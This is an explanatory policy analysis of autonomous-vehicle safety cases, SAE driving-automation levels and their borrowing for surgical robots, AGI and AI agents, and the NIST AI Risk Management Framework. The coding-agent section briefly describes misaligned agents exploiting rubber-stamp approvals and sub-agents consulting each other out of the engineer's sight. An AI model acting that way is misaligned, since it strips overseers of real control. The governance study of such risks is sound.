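In April 2025 the California DMV proposed to replace its 2018 approach with a mandatory safety case, which the new UN regulation also requires. It revised the text twice after public comment and adopted it on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to submit a comprehensive description of its safety case whenever it applies for a permit to test vehicles, with or without a driver in the car. Another order applies the same requirement to deployment.

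The description must cover five kinds of evidence: functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety deals with faults in the equipment. Safety of the intended function deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misreads a scene. The company must also address 14 "core safety information elements" or justify leaving any out.

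This time California took its list of 14 elements from an industry group rather than from NHTSA. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) credits a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which is linked to SAE International. About half of the elements have a counterpart in NHTSA's ADS 2.0.

| California core element, 2026 | Closest element in ADS 2.0 |
|---|---|
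| Use case | None |
| Operational design domain | Operational design domain |
| System design | System safety |
| Vehicle integration | None |
| Validation and verification testing | Validation methods |
| Human-machine interactions | Human-machine interface |
| Safety management systems | None |
| Fleet operations and maintenance | None |
| Remote operations | None |
| Incident response and analysis | Vehicle cybersecurity, in part |
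| Post-crash response and data | Post-crash ADS behavior; data recording |
| First responder interactions | None |
| Cybersecurity | Vehicle cybersecurity |
| Misuse mitigation | Consumer education and training, in part |

Most of the new headings concern running a fleet, which involves mechanics, remote staff and a procedure for dealing with the fire department. NHTSA wrote its 2017 list mainly for companies that design vehicles. Four of the NHTSA elements have no heading of their own in the California list: object and event detection, fallback, crashworthiness and compliance with traffic law. The lack of a crashworthiness heading is easy to explain, since only the federal government sets vehicle performance standards.

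SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Core Automated Vehicle Safety Information* (2024) presents the consortium's list as a way for companies to explain their approach to safety clearly to different audiences, which is close to the purpose of the VSSA. The consortium did not write the list for permit applications, but California's DMV reviews companies' answers before it issues a permit, may consult outside experts, and plans to go back to the safety case when it looks into incidents on the road.

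California describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that provides a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". The British Ministry of Defence had used almost the same phrase years earlier in a safety standard for military systems, and engineers in the car industry have since adopted it. The British definition adds that the system must be safe for a given application in a given environment. California's definition omits this, although companies that want to operate without a driver must describe the operational design domain as one of the 14 elements.

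The California DMV softened its proposal in response to industry comments. The 2025 version required safety performance indicators, which show whether a claim in the safety case still holds, but the final definition omits them. The DMV's 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons* says that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so companies must explain which standards and methods they used. They must also describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but they do not have to submit all of it. The DMV therefore judges the safety case partly from the company's own summary of the evidence, though it can ask for more.

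Before applying for each new permit stage, a company needs at least 50,000 test miles for most light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV based the lower figure on data from companies that had already earned driverless permits. It also stopped collecting reports of every "disengagement", when the automated system switches off or a test driver takes over, because these gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. California eventually dropped the poorly suited disengagement reports, but only years after R Street had called them problematic in 2017.

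The new method of borrowing also gives the DMV control of the text. In 2017 California's rule pointed to a federal letter, and the duty disappeared when NHTSA dropped the letter. In 2026 the DMV wrote the consortium's topics into the regulation itself. If the consortium revises its list, California's will stay the same until the DMV goes through another rulemaking. This protects the requirement from outside changes but makes it somewhat harder to update.

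The 2026 rules open California's roads to driverless heavy trucks, and in August 2026 the Teamsters union sued the DMV over that change, as CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports. In November the DMV barred the robotaxi company Waymo from state freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The rules define that term as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. The DMV had aligned the definition with federal transportation thresholds, and it was now using the term to keep cars off freeways.

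### The UN regulation

The UN global technical regulation of June 2026 comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which both the United States and Canada take part. Besides the safety management system and the safety case, it provides for track and road tests and requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles in use and report safety problems.

In 2019 the forum adopted a framework document that the United States had proposed with the European Union, Japan and China. Its priorities included system safety, the human-machine interface, object and event detection, the operational design domain, validation and cybersecurity, all of which are also in ADS 2.0, the American checklist. The framework called fallback "failsafe response," added software updates, and listed consumer education, crashworthiness and post-crash behavior lower down as further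 issues. It probably drew on the American checklist, since the two share so many headings and the United States was a sponsor, though the other sponsors had their own work to draw on.

The duties come from other industries. Aviation regulators developed safety management systems with four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. California's 2026 rules list the same four. Safety cases come from high-hazard industries, and Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. UN working groups then combined these tools with a program of tests. The UN regulation requires a developer to argue that the vehicle is safe, support the argument with evidence, and keep checking it after the vehicle is on the road, whereas a developer that publishes a VSSA can choose what to say about each topic.

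## The levels of driving automation applied to surgery, AI agents and general AI

NHTSA's 2017 guidance and Canada's 2019 version both apply to vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Those levels come from J3016, a standard that SAE International first issued in January 2014. Smith announced it in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* as a 12-page report built around six levels. By 2021 the standard had grown to 41 pages, and SAE was issuing it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

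The German Federal Highway Research Institute had already published levels of driving automation in a study of its legal consequences. SAE's committee largely adopted them and added a sixth level for a vehicle that can drive anywhere, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

### Who does what, and when

J3016 breaks driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. It leaves out deciding where and when to travel. The level depends on who does each part, who responds when the system fails or reaches its limits (the fallback), and whether the system works only within an operational design domain.

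| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when asked | Limited |
| 4 High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
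| 5 Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

The levels apply to individual features, so one car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking.

The sharpest division is between Levels 2 and 3. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains it to the public as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it is Level 2 because they have to keep watching and may need to take over without warning. A Level 3 feature lets the person in the driver's seat do something else until the car asks for help. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair, Barbara Wendling, explained that a Level 3 car must therefore handle every urgent situation itself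 before handing over. She also rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus", saying there are "no in-betweens".

NHTSA's 2013 scale stopped at Level 4, which meant full self-driving. On SAE's scale, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself only under certain conditions, so the same number had two meanings. In 2016 NHTSA adopted the definitions in SAE's J3016 standard for consistency and told manufacturers that it expected them to classify their systems under it. A private committee's definitions then determined which vehicles counted as "highly automated" in federal policy.

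The line between Levels 2 and 3 mattered more a year later, when NHTSA dropped Level 2 from its guidance and left each company to determine its own system's level. J3016 gives outsiders little help in checking that level, because it reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and SAE says no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Two cars that behave much alike on the road could therefore be classified as Level 2 and Level 3 because only one maker tells the driver to keep watching.

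### Disputes over the scale

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, call the levels misleading. They argue that the typology once gave engineers some clarity but now benefits technology developers far more than the public. They would rather describe the conditions in which a vehicle works than how autonomous it is.

Philip Koopman (2021) of Carnegie Mellon University blames much of the public confusion on a scale that mostly reflects an engineer's view, not a driver's. Koopman proposes a second set of categories, based on the driver's responsibilities, to use alongside the levels. According to *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a vehicle that does only the minimum J3016 requires at Level 2 or 3 is unlikely to be safe. Safety at Level 2 depends on whether the human supervisor can step in effectively, and Koopman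 warns in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between supervised and driverless systems. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) asked Congress to include Level 2 features in automated-vehicle regulation.

SAE defends J3016 as a taxonomy that was never a measure of safety. It imposes no requirements, and SAE says it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe just because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. A higher level also doesn't mean a more advanced feature. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago, while a Level 3 feature that works on open roads and in bad weather needs much better technology. Wendling called the scale a convention that could have been different, and pointed out that people couldn't have these arguments without it.

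This answers the charge that J3016 is a bad safety standard. It is less convincing as a defence of how regulators use the standard, because SAE lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among its purposes. SAE also says that it changed the German levels to provide a "step-wise progression", so it is partly responsible when readers see the levels as a ladder. NHTSA itself chose in 2017 to use the line between Levels 2 and 3 to decide who got safety advice.

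### Surgical robots

Other fields copied the numbered ladder more faithfully than they copied the definitions.

| Level | Surgical robots | General AI: performance | General AI: autonomy | AI agents: the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | No AI | No AI | – |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Emerging | AI as a tool | Operator |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Competent | AI as a consultant | Collaborator |
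| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Expert | AI as a collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | High autonomy | Exceptional | AI as an expert | Approver |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Superhuman | AI as an agent | Observer |

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, observed that medical robots, unlike cars, had no defined levels of autonomy, and proposed six to start a discussion. At Level 1, the surgeon has continuous control and the robot guides or steadies the movement. At Level 2, the surgeon might mark where a row of stitches should go and let the robot sew them. At Level 3, the robot works out possible strategies, and a person chooses or approves one.

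The surgical levels have names close to SAE's, but Level 4 differs in the supervision it requires. A Level 4 car needs nobody to supervise it within its operational design domain, while a Level 4 surgical robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, like a trainee operating in front of a senior surgeon. A hospital manager who knew only the driving scale would wrongly assume that the robot needs no supervision.

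The surgical scale also has no operational design domain. Yang and colleagues noted that medical robots, unlike cars, span a "practically limitless" range of tasks, environments, technology and risk. They wanted general categories for these factors too, because a Level 3 surgical robot and a Level 3 robot that helps people at home may raise different regulatory questions.

Surgery also poses a legal difficulty, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. The agency cleared the first surgical robot in 1993 as a moderate-risk device, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. Yang and colleagues expected the FDA to treat some future robots as high-risk devices, which cost an average of $94 million to bring to market in one industry survey, against $31 million by the usual route for moderate-risk devices. At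 Level 5, and possibly Level 4, a robot would also be practicing medicine, so they suggested that the FDA could certify its design while the medical profession licensed it as a surgeon. In driving, NHTSA similarly regulates vehicles while the states license drivers.

### General AI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They credited the driving levels with allowing clear discussion of policy and progress, and hoped their own levels would provide a similar common language.

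Their main scale measures performance, which J3016 deliberately leaves out. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rated narrow and general systems separately, and in 2023 they put AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at Level 5 among narrow systems and ChatGPT at Level 1 among general ones. They did not propose a benchmark or settle which tasks a general system must master, so anyone using the levels in a rule would first have to do both. The later version, *Position* (2023), renamed Level 4 from "virtuoso" to "exceptional".

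A second scale, for autonomy, is closer to SAE's because it describes how people and AI share the work. Better performance makes higher autonomy possible, but people can still choose less of it, just as a learner might practice in a Level 0 car after Level 5 cars are common. Each level comes with example risks, such as excessive trust at Level 2 and misalignment (an AI pursuing goals that people did not intend) at Level 5. Morris and colleagues acknowledge an implicit assumption that a Level 5 system can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight. It is therefore unclear where to put a system that runs unsupervised and behaves badly on the DeepMind scale. SAE avoids making good behavior part of a level.

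### AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It illustrates every level with the same example, an agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the work and gets search suggestions from the agent. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant answers the agent's questions and can pause it, but may have no way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, for example at a login page, or needs permission for a consequential step. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

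The model and its tools stay the same throughout, because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice by the developer, separate from capability. That resembles SAE's "design intent", but they want an outside body, such as a government institute, to check the choice. A developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", modeled on the safety case. The outside body would run its own tests, then issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment.

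The proposed test starts with no human help and adds it until the agent succeeds often enough. This makes the level depend on capability again. An agent designed to run without human input, but too weak to finish the job alone, would get a lower level than its design implies, even though in practice nobody could give it the help that level assumes.

The word "consultant" also changed meaning between the two scales. It refers to the AI at Level 2 of the DeepMind scheme, but to the user at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the AI is in charge of the work.

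New schemes continue to appear. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one based on how many tasks a system can automate. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for a single framework and proposes six levels for scientific work. Its scheme is closer to SAE's than most because its levels do not measure intelligence or scientific merit, and its Level 3 keeps the system within a predefined question and set of experiments. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats each step up its scale as an increase in risk, which SAE says its own level numbers can't show, and argues on that basis against building agents at the highest level.

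By July 2026 such levels had reached governance advice for companies. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a non-government text that helps organizations sort the agents they build for themselves by risk, adopts the Feng levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. It cites J3016 to show that a scale can anchor regulation in a safety-critical field. J3016 did anchor regulation, but the 2017 guidance is an awkward precedent for using levels to measure risk, because it left out the Level 2 systems that Koopman considers a pressing danger.

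### A coding agent that works for a day

Suppose a company asks a coding agent one morning to move its billing software to a new database. The agent works until evening, writing code, running tests and starting a dozen other agents to do parts of the job. The main agent messages an engineer whenever it needs approval.

The driving levels are designed for one task with known parts. Every trip involves steering, so it always makes sense to ask who steers. Much of the coding agent's work is closer to what J3016 leaves out, such as deciding what to do first, which jobs to hand to other agents and whether to rewrite a program. Because levels apply to individual features, the company could set one level for editing code and another for changing live data. That would help, but J3016 is written for cars whose features engage one after another, while a dozen agents may be doing all of these things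 at once.

The levels also assume that a person can take over. Pausing is easier for software than for a moving car, because an agent can usually stop for an hour without harm, although stopping halfway through moving live data could be a problem. It is harder for the engineer to understand the work well enough to take over. By the afternoon, that might mean reading thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, and clicking "approve" is much easier. Feng and colleagues worry about this rubber-stamping, and about misaligned agents that exploit it to win approval for risky actions. Their definition of a user creates another gap because it includes AIs. If the dozen agents each consult the main agent about their plans, they could all rank at Level 3 without the engineer seeing any of the questions.

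A third assumption is that the system works in a bounded setting. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them. A company can do something similar by running the agent in a closed environment with restricted permissions. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose can also become invalid if the agent's tools or environment change. However, a coding agent can write new tools for itself and pass them to other agents, perhaps several times in one morning. The outside body would have to either certify every tool the agent might build or forbid it to build any, and a ban would make the agent much less useful.

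Finally, the levels imply that the main safety questions depend on the division of labor. This works fairly well in driving, where the urgent question is whether the driver is watching at Level 2 and whether the system drives well at Level 4. But the harm a coding agent can do depends heavily on what it has access to. Feng and colleagues account for this by separating autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act, which grows with the agent's tools. A supervised agent with the password to the real billing system can do far more damage after one careless approval than an unsupervised agent working on a sealed copy.

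They give a similar example of two agents, one that can earn money on its own and one that needs a user to click "approve" first. The agents are at different levels but pose similar risks. If a regulator applied strict rules only to Level 5 agents, a developer could avoid the rules by adding an approval button, much as a carmaker could stay outside the 2017 guidance by designing a feature that requires the driver to keep watching.

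## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: origins and contents

The driving levels classify a system but don't cover how its owner should manage the risks. NIST addressed risk management for AI of every kind in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which it published on January 26, 2023. The agency reused the structure of guidance it had written for computer security nine years earlier.

### The cybersecurity model

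In February 2013, after a bill to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks had failed in the Senate, President Obama ordered NIST to develop voluntary guidance with industry. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. It sorted security work into five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function had categories, and their subcategories described results without prescribing methods. For example, one subcategory called for an organization to have an inventory of its devices, but a hospital and a power company could each decide how to keep one.

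A company could also write a profile, a selection of the framework's results that mattered to it. It could compare a profile of its current position with one of its target to see what work remained. The framework was voluntary in 2014, but in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. Congress also listed aspects of trustworthiness that NIST had to define, including safety, privacy, explainability, fairness and bias. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency asked the public for information, held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

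| | Cybersecurity Framework, 2014 | AI RMF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Presidential order | Act of Congress |
| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Functions | Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage |
| Categories | 22 | 19 |
| Subcategories | 98 | 72 |
| Profiles | Current and target | Current and target, plus profiles for a particular use or technology |
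| Scale of maturity | Four tiers | None |

NIST kept the structure of its cybersecurity framework but wrote new content for it. The cybersecurity functions follow the course of an attack, from preparation to recovery. The AI functions instead follow an organization's decisions about a system, because AI can harm people without an attacker, even when it works as its owner intended. NIST also dropped the four tiers that organizations had used to describe how mature their risk management was.

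Govern later appeared in NIST's cybersecurity guidance too. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists the six functions of the 2024 Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The AI RMF had a Govern function a year earlier, but NIST's 2020 privacy framework already had one, so the AI RMF was not the only possible source.

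### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It adapted this definition from an international standard on risk management and a White House circular on federal information. The consequences can be good or bad and can affect individuals, communities, organizations or the environment. NIST gives no formula for combining likelihood and severity.

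NIST also borrowed its definition of an AI system, adapting it from an international standard and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Congress had used the OECD's wording too, so the definitions in the 2020 Act and the framework are nearly identical. The Act's definition includes the phrase "human-defined objectives", but NIST left out "human-defined", which leaves room for systems that set some of their own goals.

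NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

NIST puts validity and reliability first because it treats them as a condition for the other characteristics. Explainability concerns how a system works, while interpretability concerns what its output means in context. The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect decisions about fairness. NIST says analysis can show how large such a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, since that depends on the values at stake.

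NIST acknowledges that there is no agreement on reliable ways to measure many AI risks, and that a system may behave differently in a laboratory than in use. It warns against assuming that a risk is high or low because nobody can measure it properly.

### Why NIST set no limits

The AI RMF does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It advises organizations to follow any limits already set by law, regulators or their profession, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where no limits exist.

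There is a good case for not setting a single risk limit. A general standards agency has no obvious way to choose one for loan scoring, insulin pumps and chatbots, and it couldn't enforce one anyway. Sector regulators know more about their fields and can enforce limits. The weakness is in areas that no regulator covers, where the organization that profits from a system also decides how much risk is acceptable.

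NIST widened the definition of harm to include people outside the organization, but it still let each organization choose its own risk tolerance. That arrangement suits cybersecurity better than AI. A company that tolerates weak security often loses data and business itself, although its customers suffer too. A lender whose model wrongly rejects good applicants may hardly notice, because the applicants bear most of the harm.

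Under the framework, an organization should stop developing and deploying a system in one situation, when the system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is occurring or "catastrophic risks are present". Work can resume once the organization can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST gives no threshold for "catastrophic" and names nobody outside the organization to judge whether a risk qualifies.

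### Four functions

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, staff, outside feedback, suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Purpose, setting, limits, expected benefits and harms |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests for each trustworthy characteristic, and tracking of risks over time |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | The decision to proceed, responses to risks, monitoring, shutdown |

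Govern applies to the whole organization. The other functions can apply to a single system, and NIST expects most users to start with Map once they have policies in place. After Map, an organization should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or use the system. In Measure, it tests the risks it identified in Map, and in Manage, it deals with them. Users should go back and forth between the functions as the system and its setting change.

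NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains the framework's subcategories, which the agency says are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence of steps. Organizations may use some and leave out others. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve each subcategory and is also voluntary.

### A lender's credit model

A lender that wants to use a machine-learning model to score applications for personal loans of up to $20,000 might choose 16 of the framework's 72 subcategories and keep a record for each.

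| Subcategory | The lender's record |
|---|---|
| Govern 1.1, legal requirements | A list of the lending laws that apply, including the duty to give rejected applicants reasons |
| Govern 1.6, inventory | An entry for the model in a register of the lender's AI systems |
| Govern 2.3, executive responsibility | The name of the executive who answers for the model |
| Govern 6.1, third parties | A review of the credit bureau and software company that supply it |
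| Map 1.1, purpose and setting | A statement that the model scores these loans and nothing else |
| Map 1.5, risk tolerance | Limits on defaults and on gaps between approval rates |
| Map 2.2, knowledge limits | A warning that scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories |
| Map 3.5, human oversight | Rules on when a loan officer must review a score |
| Measure 1.1, choice of measures | A list of the risks the lender will test and those it can't |
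| Measure 2.5, validity | A comparison of predicted and actual defaults on past loans |
| Measure 2.9, explanation | A check that the reasons given to applicants match what lowered their scores |
| Measure 2.11, fairness | Approval rates for different groups of applicants |
| Manage 1.1, decision to proceed | A signed decision to launch the model or not |
| Manage 1.3, responses to risks | A plan for each serious problem the tests found |
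| Manage 2.4, deactivation | Instructions for switching the model off, and who may do it |
| Manage 4.1, monitoring | A schedule of checks after launch, and a way for applicants to appeal |

Under Map 1.5, the lender decides that no more than 4 percent of approved borrowers should default. It also decides that the approval rate for applicants aged 62 and over should be at least 80 percent of the rate for younger applicants. In the fairness test under Measure 2.11, the model approves 60 percent of younger applicants and 45 percent of older ones. The older applicants' rate is only 75 percent of the younger applicants' rate, so the model fails.

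The developers trace the gap to one input, the number of months in the applicant's current job, which is zero for retired people. NIST's options for responding to a risk under Manage 1.3 include mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting it. The lender chooses to mitigate the risk by replacing the input with total income, including pensions. The new model approves 51 percent of older applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.85. Expected defaults rise from 3.1 to 3.3 percent, still within the limit, and the executive signs the decision to launch.

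If the lender had set its limit at 70 percent, the original model would have passed. The lender would have had the same 16 records, equally complete, and could have claimed just as accurately that it followed the AI RMF. Federal law against lending discrimination would apply in both cases, but a customer told only that the lender "uses the NIST framework" couldn't tell which model it had chosen.

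The NIST framework doesn't require a lender to show its records to anyone outside the company. NHTSA wanted developers of automated vehicles to publish their self-assessments, but NIST collects nothing from the organizations that use its framework. A bank's records may still reach its supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework that covers credit decisions and has headings for permitted use, vendor risk, testing and documentation.

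### Profiles

The lender's model fits the four functions well because it has one purpose and a measurable result. For other systems, NIST relies on profiles. A profile applies the AI RMF's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting, application or technology, according to the Generative AI Profile's definition, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*.

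President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST published the Generative AI Profile on July 26, 2024, the day it was due. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile remained in place.

NIST's Generative AI Profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, harmful bias, threats to information integrity such as misinformation, environmental impacts, and confabulation, where a system confidently states something false. The profile lists just over 200 suggested actions and ties each to a subcategory of the AI RMF and to the risks it addresses. If the lender added a chatbot to explain its decisions, for example, it could use the profile to check for invented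 reasons, since the framework's own subcategories don't mention confabulation.

The Cyber AI Profile has a confusingly similar name but belongs to the Cybersecurity Framework. The AI RMF has only one subcategory on testing security and resilience, Measure 2.7, and refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for more. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through that framework's six functions with three aims: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. An organization that runs no AI might therefore still need the guidance on the third.

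That text was a preliminary draft, open for comment from December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026. NIST then held three working sessions in April and May. NIST (2026) showed participants a roadmap with a question mark beside a second preliminary draft, and with an initial public draft and another workshop before the final version. According to the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November.

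The newest profile is at an earlier stage. On April 7, 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced NIST's plan for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Operators would use it to choose risk management practices and to tell suppliers what they need from an AI system. These needs are stricter than most, and Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behavior (the same input always produces the same response), explainability, and the ability to fail safely.

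In one of Sheh and Stanley's examples, operators watch a plant monitoring system for environmental changes that take it outside "verified regions of validity". This is close to the idea of an operational design domain, although they do not credit the driving standard. Another example is an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks on its own, with tested guardrails. The note invites operators to explain which existing guidance they would have to reinterpret before it made sense for their equipment.

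### Words the White House wants changed

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. NIST repeats the instruction in a notice above the web version of its *Executive Summary* (2023).

The Core has few such references and never mentions misinformation or climate change by name. The closest it comes to climate change is Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models. The Generative AI Profile covers misinformation, but it is a separate document that NIST's notice does not mention.

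Govern 3 gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions, and under Map 1.2, the people who establish a system's context should reflect demographic diversity. NIST gives the practical reason that a diverse team shares more assumptions openly and so notices more problems. In the credit example, a team with a retired member might have questioned the "months in current job" input before any test.

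Deleting all of Govern 3 would also remove Govern 3.2, which is about defining who oversees an AI system and is unrelated to diversity. If NIST moved that item and renumbered the rest, everyone who has matched their own rules to the old numbers would have to update their references. NIST could avoid this by rewriting the headings and keeping the numbers. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, is less likely to be removed because the Action Plan does not list it and the 2020 Act requires the framework to define both terms.

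On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Documents governed by statute are exempt. The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now, but the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

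Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. Under the order, the lender's credit model also counts as Super Intelligence because its predictions influence real decisions. The OCC uses the term in this sense when it lists credit decisions among banks' uses of SI.

NIST adopted the new name quickly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old AI page, which it retitled by the day after the order, and it still has a link to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The new term then appeared in a run of publications in November:

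- On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop that had taken place in May, months before the order.
- On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems, including "Agentic SI Systems", with comments due by December 18.
- On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on another draft.

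The change in terminology is incomplete. On the Cyber SI Profile page, NIST explains "Generative SI" but links to a draft with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Giella found a similar mix of terms at the State and Energy departments. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

So far the new vocabulary has not changed the scope. It is still a nuisance for anyone who borrows from NIST, since a Canadian or Californian agency that copies a passage on "SI systems" has to change the term back. It also makes copying harder to trace, because two documents with the same content may no longer share the phrases used in a text search.

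### No version 2.0 yet

NIST had released no version 2.0 of the AI RMF by early December 2026, although several websites have announced one. In 2026 the agency has described version 1.0 as under revision, both on its main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, and in the notice about the Action Plan. NIST does not mention a new version on the page for its SI program, which it updated after the September order. The websites may have confused the AI RMF with the Cybersecurity Framework, which does have a version 2.0.

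The next version may not be 2.0. Under NIST's numbering system, a major revision changes the first number and a minor one changes only the second, so a version that only removed the words the Action Plan objects to could reasonably be 1.1. NIST also planned a separate review, with formal input from the AI community, by 2028. The 2023 text, including Govern 3, stands until NIST publishes a revision.

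## The NIST framework in federal agencies, finance and other countries

Federal agencies must use NIST's cybersecurity framework, but the AI RMF has never been mandatory for them. Two senators introduced a bill in November 2023 that would have required agencies to use the AI RMF, but that Congress ended without passing it. Other bodies have adopted parts of the AI RMF, and those parts vary in how binding they are.

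### Federal agencies

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed on October 30, 2023, listed the AI RMF among the White House initiatives that the administration would build on, and gave several agencies work that depended on it. Besides requesting the Generative AI Profile from NIST, Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the framework "as appropriate" into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. Officials were then to take steps toward making those guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory. Homeland Security published the guidelines in April 2024 and arranged them under NIST's four functions. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the guidelines never became generally mandatory.

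The order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Biden wanted some of these practices to come from the AI RMF and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, including checking data quality, monitoring systems in use and letting people appeal adverse decisions to a human.

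OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, carried this out. Agencies had until December 2024 to apply the minimum practices to a system or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. One commenter on the draft doubted that OMB could order an agency to stop using AI. OMB (2024) answered that the AI in Government Act of 2020 supported the requirement.

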